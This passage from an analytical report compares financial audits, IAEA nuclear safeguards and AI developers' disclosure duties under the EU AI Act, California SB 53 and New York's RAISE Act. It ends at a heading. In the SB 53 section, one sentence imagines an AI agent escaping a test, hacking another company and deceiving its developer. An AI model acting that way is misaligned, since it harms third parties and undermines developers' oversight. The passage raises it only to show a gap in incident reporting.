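A substantive analytical procedure needs an expectation for a particular account. Auditors can also search for figures that are unusual compared with those of other companies or with ordinary data, to decide where to look more closely.

One such screen uses Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is:

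**P(d) = log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/d)**

Under Benford's law, about 30.1 per cent of the numbers should start with 1, 17.6 per cent with 2, and so on down to 4.6 per cent with 9. The pattern arises partly from growth. A company with sales of 1 million has to double them before the first digit changes to 2, but one with sales of 9 million needs to grow only 11 per cent to reach 10 million. The law works best on amounts that range from very small to very large. It doesn't work on telephone numbers, or on payments that nearly all fall between 400 and 600.

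Suppose a manager can approve invoices below 5,000 without a second signature and starts submitting fake ones for 4,900. Under Benford's law, about 969 of 10,000 honest invoices should begin with 4, with a standard deviation of about 30. If the auditor investigates departures of about two standard deviations or more, adding 40 fake invoices will trigger an investigation only about 23 per cent of the time, although the manager has stolen 196,000. Adding 100 fake invoices raises the chance to about 86 per cent.

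An auditor who tests all nine digits separately this way will also investigate many honest companies. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is about 37 per cent. Richard Cleary and Jay Thibodeau warned auditors of this problem in 2005. A single test of all the digits together avoids it, but an honest company can still fail that test for innocent reasons, such as selling a popular product that costs 49.

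Some evidence suggests that Benford's law can help detect misstatements in whole sets of accounts. Dan Amiram, Zahn Bozanic and Ethan Rouen (2015), in *Financial Statement Errors*, found that US companies' corrected accounts followed the law more closely than the original, misstated versions. Larger departures from it also helped predict which companies the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would later accuse of misreporting. But this is an average tendency, so it gives an auditor little basis for accusing any one company.

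The Beneish M-score looks for combinations of changes that often accompany manipulated profits. Messod Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, published it in 1999 in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*:

**M = −4.84 + 0.920 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI**

DSRI measures whether customers' unpaid bills have grown relative to sales, which can happen when a company records sales that never took place. SGI measures sales growth. TATA is the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, as a share of total assets. The other terms track profit margins, asset quality, depreciation, overheads and debt. Every term except TATA compares this year with last year, so a company where nothing changes scores 1 on each. If its TATA is zero, its M-score is −2.48, and higher scores are more suspicious.

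If sales grow 30 per cent, customers' unpaid bills rise 50 per cent relative to sales, and total accruals equal 5 per cent of total assets, the score becomes −1.52, which is high enough for the model to flag the company. The company may have invented sales, or it may have won many new customers by giving them longer to pay.

At one of the cut-offs Beneish tested, the M-score flagged 76 per cent of the known manipulators and 17.5 per cent of the other companies. If 10 companies in every 1,000 manipulate their accounts, an auditor would get about 8 correct alarms and 173 false ones. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (2022), Beneish and Patrick Vorst compared seven fraud prediction models, including the M-score, and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud it identified. They concluded that with any of the seven, auditors would spend more on following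 up false alarms than they would save. The M-score did have a net benefit for investors, who can avoid a suspicious company's shares without having to prove fraud.

### False evidence at Wirecard

At Wirecard, a German payments company, an auditor compared the accounts with outside evidence that was false. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that 1.9 billion euros, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The money was supposedly in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines. The accounting firm EY had approved the company's accounts for about a decade.

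Wirecard said it relied on partner companies to process card payments in countries where it had no licence. The partners supposedly paid Wirecard's share of the income into the trust accounts. This story explained both the reported profits and the growing cash balance, so an auditor who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later concluded that the partner business had not existed.

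An auditor normally tests a cash balance by writing to the bank and asking how much is in the account. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY had not obtained this confirmation directly from the Singapore bank where Wirecard said it kept much of its cash. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY checked with them in June 2020, they replied that the documents were forgeries and that Wirecard was not a customer. EY refused to approve the accounts for 2019, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

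EY said it had faced an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even very thorough audits may not uncover collusion. This is a fair defence when a bank employee gives auditors a skilful forgery, but it is less convincing for the Singapore account, where EY could have asked the bank. Germany's audit regulator found in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it 500,000 euros and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain other important businesses.

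At Wirecard, the auditor's evidence and the company's records both came from the people committing the fraud, so a match between the two proved little. The same problem arises when a nuclear inspector and an operator share a faulty sampling tool. An outside document is independent evidence only if the inspected party can't alter it before it reaches the inspector or have someone else forge it.

### New rules on fraud and forged documents

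For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, auditors who follow the international standards must apply a revised fraud standard, ISA 240. According to IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), several high-profile corporate failures had increased public scrutiny of auditors. The standard says that auditors must:

- design tests without favouring evidence that supports the managers' account
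- learn how the company's whistleblower programme works
- presume, except in limited circumstances, that there is a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue
- investigate suspected fraud unless it is clearly inconsequential
- check before finishing that they have enough evidence about the fraud risks they identified

The revision also strengthens existing rules on testing journal entries, which managers can use to change the books directly, and on making some audit tests unpredictable. Unpredictable tests help for the same reason as random nuclear inspections. A manager who knows the auditor always counts stock at the three largest warehouses can hide a shortage in a fourth. Auditors of listed companies must say more in their public reports about the fraud risks that needed most of their attention.

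The IAASB's August 2026 proposals deal more directly with forgery. Under the current guidance, auditors may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. The board would remove that language and ask auditors to evaluate whether information is reliable, including whether it is authentic where that matters for the test. Auditors would not have to authenticate every document.

The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Amendments* (August 2024) approved PCAOB rules on using technology to analyse electronic information. Under these rules, auditors must evaluate the reliability of outside documents that a company gives them in electronic form, such as a PDF of a bank statement. The Center for Audit Quality feared that auditors might have to check thousands of files for alterations. For large cash balances, it is simpler for auditors to avoid relying on the company's copy, and a PCAOB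 standard now generally requires them to confirm cash with the bank or get direct access to the bank's information.

The abandoned AS 2305 proposal would have extended this idea to other accounts that depend on outside information, by requiring auditors to examine relevant information from the external source. The Center for Audit Quality opposed the requirement because it would limit auditors' judgement about how much evidence they needed. The Wirecard case supports such a rule, at least for large balances, because EY's judgement about this was a large part of the problem.

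### How often auditors find fraud

Inspection results suggest that auditors often do too little testing. In 2024 the PCAOB found that in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the share fell from 26 to 20 per cent. An auditor can do poor work on accurate books, so these figures do not measure how many companies had false accounts. The PCAOB also picks many of the audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better.

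External auditors seldom discover fraud committed by a company's own staff. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from around the world. External audits first detected no more than 3 per cent of them. Tips led to 43 per cent of the discoveries, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors, who work for the company all year, found 15 per cent.

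These figures make external auditors look worse than they are. About 90 per cent of the cases involved employees stealing or misusing company property, and the median loss across all cases was $104,000. A loss that small would usually be far below materiality at a large company, so its auditor would have no reason to design tests to find it. Only 6 per cent of the cases involved false financial statements, with a median loss of $1 million, and those frauds typically lasted 24 months before detection. A company with annual audits would therefore often have received at least one clean report while the fraud continued.

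The ACFE study also suggests that forgery is common. Fraudsters created false physical documents in 39 per cent of its cases and false electronic documents in 28 per cent. However, investigators submitted these cases voluntarily, and the study does not include undiscovered frauds.

Research on large companies gives auditors a somewhat better record. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors brought about 10 per cent to light, compared with 17 per cent for employees and 7 per cent for the SEC. These figures exclude frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an audit to expose them. There may be many such cases, but nobody can observe how many.

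In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three researchers estimated how many frauds go undetected. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors in 2002, and regulators, journalists and investors examined them unusually closely. Much more fraud came to light at these companies than at similar ones, although the researchers found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest beforehand. They concluded that auditors and everyone else together normally detect only about a third of corporate frauds. The true share may be even lower, because the calculation assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.

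## What an unexplained difference or a refusal of access proves

When inspectors or auditors find something that does not fit the declaration, or cannot get access, they have to decide what that proves. The IAEA moves from a first question to a formal accusation in stages that give the state several chances to explain.

### From a first question to the Security Council

Most problems remain implementation issues, such as a late report or a camera that loses power, and agency staff resolve them with the state.

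A discrepancy is more serious. It is an inconsistency among records, reports and inspectors' observations that still needs an explanation. If the books list 40 drums of uranium in a store and inspectors count 39, they first look for an innocent cause, such as a move that morning that no one has recorded yet.

An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that keeps the inspectorate from drawing a conclusion. Possible anomalies include a discrepancy of at least one significant quantity, a seal that someone has tampered with, and a refusal to let inspectors into a place the agency has a right to access. A refusal matters even if the place contains nothing of concern, because inspectors cannot confirm that.

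Many refusals fall outside this definition because the agency has no right to the access it wants. On a routine inspection, the IAEA explains, inspectors may go only to strategic points agreed with the state and look at the accounting records. If an inspector at a fuel plant asks to see a research laboratory across the road, the manager can say no without breaking the agreement. Under an Additional Protocol, the agency might have a right to visit the same laboratory, and then a refusal would count. (AI developers' silence raises a similar problem, since few of them have accepted a duty to answer inspectors.)

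The agency can ask for a special inspection if routine inspections and the state's explanations do not give it enough information to do its job. This may involve extra visits, or access to places and information that routine inspections do not cover. The agency has to consult the state first and needs its agreement to go anywhere new. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can decide that action is essential and urgent, and call on the state to act without delay. The agency has seldom used special inspections. Romania's new government invited one in 1992, after the fall of a regime that had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium.

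The Board can then make two findings. It can find non-compliance, which means that the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The agency's Statute requires the Board to report this to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also find that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board may report this to the Security Council too, after giving the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board therefore doesn't have to prove that a state is building a bomb before it acts.

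### North Korea, 1992 to 1994

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its initial report that May, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity. It said workers at Yongbyon had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant and took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Laboratories can work out when someone last purified plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, slowly turns into another element, americium-241. Purification removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After *t* years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is approximately:

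**ratio = 2<sup>t/14.3</sup> − 1**

Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of 14.3 years. A sample purified one year ago has about 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241. After two years it has 10, and after three years 16. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, the samples should all have had the same age. Instead, their ages indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium, so at least some of the waste came from making plutonium that inspectors had not seen.

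These results contradicted the declaration, but inspectors could not tell from them how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors can use a wipe sample to date the work in a room, but not to tell whether workers produced grams or kilograms. To estimate the amount, they needed the rest of the waste. American satellite images showed two places near the plant that seemed to hold it, and North Korea appeared to have tried to disguise both.

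In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites unconnected to nuclear work and that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country. The Board called on North Korea to allow the visit, and on 12 March the country announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and reported the case to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect.

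Inspectors could also investigate the past through the fuel in the Yongbyon reactor. North Korea said this was the original load from 1986, in which case the rods should have shown the effects of about eight years in the reactor. If workers had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989, the rods would have spent much less time there, and the missing load could have supplied plutonium for a bomb. The agency wanted to set aside about 300 of the 8,000 or so rods, chosen by their position in the reactor, and measure them later. But in May and June 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel in a way that made it impossible to tell where each rod had been.

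North Korea left the IAEA that June. In October it agreed with the United States to freeze the plants at Yongbyon, but the deal postponed the inspection of the two waste sites for years, and the inspection never took place. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

In 1993, the samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration were stronger evidence against it than its refusal of access, and the later test does not change that. South Africa's production records also did not match its declaration at first, and access to records and sites helped to resolve the difference. North Korea's refusal stopped inspectors from finding out whether its mismatch had an innocent explanation, or how much plutonium was involved.

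### Iran, 2019 to 2026

In Iran, too, inspectors found signs of undeclared work before they lost access. According to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), the IAEA had been investigating traces of uranium at three undeclared locations since 2018, and questions about two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin, were still open in June 2024. Iran said it had declared everything it had to. Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises 'serious' safety concerns* (2025) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied in March 2025 that this was inconsistent with the uranium particles inspectors had found.

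The traces did not show how much uranium had been at these places or where it went. Western officials suspect the traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, while Iran says its nuclear work is entirely peaceful.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

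Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, gives the agency's last estimate of the stockpile before the attacks. The stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all 440.9 kg were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

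The agency does not know how much of this uranium remains or where it is. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency warned in January 2026 that it would be unable to rule out diversion, but little changed. In the months before the June report, it inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

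The next report, on 1 September, recorded no progress. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the resolution's four sponsors, the Statute had required this since the June 2025 finding, but the Board had repeatedly delayed it to give Iran more time. The council is unlikely to act, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any measure. A referral in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions.

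Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks began that day. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency wrote that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr. The agency had been unable to check the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, far longer than its one-month detection goal.

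Iran still blamed the attacks. In September its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, called safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). In November, Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported his argument that holding Iran responsible would blame the victim instead of the aggressor. This defence has some force, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and US and Iranian forces were exchanging strikes in the week of the September vote. Iran may also fear that telling anyone where its uranium is would help its enemies bomb it, whatever it plans to do with the material.

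The four sponsors replied in another statement, the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that according to the agency there was no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out. This does not fully answer Iran's objection, because a building with no radiation hazard could still be a missile target.

But the war can't explain all of Iran's conduct. The finding of non-compliance came before the first attack and concerned questions that had been open for years. Iran could also have sent the agency an account of its uranium without letting anyone visit. The June 2025 attacks left 13 declared facilities untouched, yet in the months before the June 2026 report Iran gave the agency no access to ten of them and no information about them. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design information at an office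 in Tehran, but by September it still hadn't been able to.

If a state believes that unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, the standard agreement requires it to promptly make arrangements with the agency that still let inspectors do their job. In Cairo in September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran ended that agreement in November, on the day the Board adopted another resolution against Iran.

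Even full access might not settle what happened to the uranium. Suppose inspectors return and find nine-tenths of the 440.9 kg, while Iran says the rest is under collapsed tunnels. The missing tenth could contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. This unexplained difference would be large enough to count as a possible anomaly, and inspectors might have to dig through the rubble to find out whether Iran was telling the truth.

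### Ukraine

Ukraine is also at war, and Russian forces have occupied its largest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia, since March 2022. Inspectors could not verify all of Ukraine's declared material, so Ukraine did not get the broader conclusion for 2025.

The European Union notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency drew a more limited safeguards conclusion for Ukraine and found no indications that would raise a proliferation concern. Ukraine's authorities had continued to cooperate and were not to blame for the gap.

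Inspectors have not seen all the declared material in either Iran or Ukraine, so both would fail if that were the only test. But inspectors also have to ask who prevented the inspection, what the state did to provide other evidence, and whether anything they had already found contradicted its declaration. The evidence against Iran is much stronger on all three questions.

### How auditors respond to missing evidence

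Financial auditors have standard ways of reporting that they could not get enough evidence. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, the type of opinion depends on whether the auditor has found an error or lacks evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem could affect.

| What the auditor found | Material, but limited to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
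| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion: the accounts as a whole are wrong |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

An auditor who gives a qualified opinion approves the accounts except for a stated problem. Suppose a company values the stock in a warehouse at 4 million, and its auditor regards errors above 3 million as material. If a fire destroys the warehouse and the only records of the stock, but everything else is in order, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion for the stock alone. If the fire destroyed the records of nearly all the company's sales, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. The auditor would not be accusing the company of fraud in either case.

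Auditors call an inability to obtain evidence a scope limitation. If managers cause it, for example by forbidding the auditor to write to a customer, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction, raise the matter with the board if they refuse, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the possible effects on the financial statements are material and pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful, or else disclaim an opinion. The auditor may also have to reconsider the risk of fraud, which would not normally be necessary if a fire had destroyed the evidence. Under the US standard, AS 3105, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes a significant restriction.

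A disclaimer of opinion can seriously harm a listed company. The SEC does not accept it as an audit of the annual accounts, so the company has not made the filing the law requires. Investors and regulators can act on that failure without waiting for proof of fraud.

Some honest organisations can't produce the evidence an auditor needs. The auditors of the US Department of Defense disclaimed an opinion on its accounts every year from 2018 to 2024. The department reported assets of about $4 trillion, but its records were too poor to support many of the figures. Such poor records are a serious accounting failure and could conceal theft, but the disclaimers did not show that anyone had stolen money.

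### Three verdicts

Inspectors and auditors need to keep three verdicts apart:

- **Violation shown:** the evidence reveals something the rules forbid, such as an undeclared reactor or invented sales.
- **Duty to cooperate breached:** the party has withheld access or information that it had agreed to provide.
- **No conclusion possible:** the inspectors lack the evidence to say whether the declaration is true.

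More than one can apply to the same case, and the evidence for one may not be enough for another.

| Case | Violation shown? | Duty to cooperate breached? | Conclusion possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Yes, undeclared plutonium work of unknown size | Yes | No |
| Iran, November 2026 | Past failures to declare material, but no proof that it diverted the 440.9 kg | Yes | Not for that stockpile |
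| Ukraine, 2025 | No | No | Yes, but not the broader conclusion |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | No fraud shown by the disclaimer | No | No |

The IAEA's term "non-compliance" can blur these distinctions. It covers both a secret weapons programme and a failure to answer questions about old uranium traces, so a reader cannot tell from the Board's finding alone what the state did.

### Should refusal count as guilt?

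Refusing agreed access is evidence of guilt but does not prove it. Honest parties seldom refuse access they have agreed to give, so a refusal is stronger evidence than ordinary secrecy, which is common to honest and dishonest parties. Suppose 2 in 100 states have a secret nuclear programme, and 80 per cent of those states would refuse a particular visit, compared with 5 per cent of honest states. A refusal would then raise the chance of a secret programme from 2 per cent to about 25 per cent. That would justify a serious investigation, even though about three in four of the states that refused would have no secret programme.

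How much a refusal proves depends heavily on what else inspectors know. If half of honest states would refuse because they are at war, a refusal raises the chance that a state is cheating only to about 3 per cent. If samples had already raised that chance to 50 per cent, the same refusal by a state at peace would raise it to about 94 per cent. These figures are invented, but they help explain why refusal was stronger evidence against North Korea, which was at peace and whose samples contradicted its declaration, than it would be against a state with a clean record and missiles landing near its reactors.

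Inspectors can learn more by offering alternatives, such as managed access or samples taken nearby. If a state says it is protecting a military secret but rejects every reasonable alternative, its explanation becomes harder to believe.

Two cases in the Middle East show that a refusal of access can correctly or wrongly suggest a violation. Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria in 2007. Bashar al-Assad's government said it was a conventional military base and, after one visit in 2008, would not let inspectors return. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*, and its Board found Syria in non-compliance.

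After Assad fell, Syria's new authorities gave inspectors access, and people who had read Syria's earlier refusal as a sign of guilt turned out to be right. The agency confirmed in 2026 that the building had been a reactor under construction (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). It also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected site, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods.

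Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors through much of the 1990s and stopped cooperating with them in 1998, which many governments wrongly took as a sign that it was hiding banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, a US-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had apparently wanted Iran to believe he might still have some.

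The other argument for treating refusal as guilt is that a cheat who expects inspectors to find something will refuse if the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for getting caught. In the deterrence formula used earlier, inspectors need a detection probability above 20 per cent if the penalty for getting caught is four times what the cheat hoped to gain. If the cheat can refuse and face a penalty of only half the gain, the threshold rises to 67 per cent.

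This is a good reason to punish refusal severely, but inspectors can do that without claiming to know what the party was hiding. Under anti-doping rules, an athlete who refuses to give a sample without a compelling justification normally faces a four-year ban, the same as for deliberately taking a banned substance. Refusal is itself a violation, so officials don't have to prove that the sample would have contained drugs. The exception for compelling justifications protects honest athletes who could not comply, such as one who needed urgent medical treatment.

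The IAEA's rules partly follow this model, since the Board can report a state for breaking its duty to cooperate or because inspectors cannot rule out diversion. But the Board has few penalties and depends on the Security Council for sanctions, which any of the council's five permanent members can veto. So a state with an ally among those members may expect refusing access to do it much less harm than letting inspectors find a violation.

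## What AI developers declare and what they normally keep secret

The law requires AI developers to declare only certain facts to certain offices, so a developer that declines to answer a question has usually broken no rule. This differs from nuclear safeguards, where a state that turns away inspectors has often broken an agreement it signed. Before inspectors treat a missing fact as a gap in a developer's declarations, they need to know whether the developer had to declare it. As of December 2026, the European Union and California impose the most detailed duties, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

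### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document how they trained each model, including the computing and energy used. They must give these documents on request to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The public sees much less, mainly a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission about these models, assess their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

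The Act states many of these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act. Signatories with the most powerful models agree to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. They also agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

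The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But the Act's rules on general-purpose models do not let officials arrive unannounced at a data centre, as nuclear inspectors can at some enrichment plants.

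### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
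- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

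SB 53 has two gaps that matter for inspectors. Developers must publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others, so a model kept for internal use might appear only in the confidential summaries. The law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser, could escape from a test and hack another company. If nobody is hurt, the developer might not have to report it unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

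SB 53 gives no official a specific right to test a model or inspect a data centre. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of at most $1 million per violation. Under the deterrence formula used earlier, if a developer saved $3 million by skipping a required step and risked a $1 million penalty, the state would need more than a 75 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. Bad publicity would add to the deterrent, but the fine alone is a weak one for companies of this size.

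The law's protection for whistleblowers may reveal more than developers' published documents do. It bars developers from punishing employees who handle safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Tips expose far more fraud than external audits do, and an engineer can report that the company skipped a test, which officials would not learn from the published documents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's, but it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services,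 listing the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. This information would help an official find the right person to question, but it would not help to check a training run. The office can demand more, and it can also consider new reporting requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
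|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable | Since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who receives confidential reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
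| Specific right to test a model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

None of these laws requires a developer to list all its chips or every large training run. Officials therefore have a baseline for individual models and for the developer's promises, but no equivalent of the initial inventory that a state gives the IAEA.

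### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers were publishing some of this information in system cards and safety frameworks before any law required it. A system card describes what a new model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks the tests found. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

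SB 53 made these voluntary documents more like declarations. A developer can put the required information in its system card. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about following it, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons. Anyone can check whether the system card mentions such a test. An official would need to talk to the experts or see their report to find out whether they had enough time and whether the developer reported their results fairly. Outside researchers can repeat some tests on the public version of a model, but that version may have different safeguards from the one the developer tested.

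### What most developers withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 AI companies on how much they make public, using 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each.

The companies were fairly open about the rules for using their products and much less open about how they had built them.

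| Share of questions answered | All 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protections against misuse and attacks | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Risks of the model | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| How the company acquired training data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| Computing, energy and water | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 100% |
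| Size and make-up of training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said how much computing they had used for the final training run and how much they had used in total, including experiments. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about the models that outsiders think used the most computing. Inspectors would most want to check those models.

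The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two years are hard to compare because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter. Also, only seven companies prepared a report for them in 2025, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search public documents for the other six.

Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs said it had used 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs to train its model, and gave figures for energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave none of these figures.

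The index covers the main models of spring 2025, before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. It measures only what companies tell the public, so a developer that scores zero for computing may since have given the AI Office the exact figure.

### Why they withhold it

The most obvious reason for developers to keep training details secret is commercial advantage. A competitor that knew how much computing a developer had used for each stage of training could copy the approach without paying for the failed experiments. OpenAI cited both competition and safety in 2023, when it released GPT-4 without describing the model's size, hardware, data or training method.

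Developers also have to protect their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying to train it and remove its safeguards. Publishing where the weights are and who can access them would make theft easier. Disclosing the exact rules of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons would help people get around it.

Authors and publishers have sued several developers for using their work, and Wan and colleagues suggest that the continuing cases also discourage companies from discussing their data. They note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

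These reasons are much stronger for some facts than for others. Knowing a training run's total energy use would do little to help someone steal the weights, though a competitor could use it to estimate how much computing the run used. Under SB 53, a developer may remove information from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not to avoid embarrassment. The developer must also describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years.

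Most of the reasons for secrecy also apply less to a confidential report than to publication. Competitors can't read what a developer files with California's Office of Emergency Services, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The remaining danger is that someone hacks the regulator or an official leaks the file, so it makes sense for officials to collect only what they need.

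### How much silence proves

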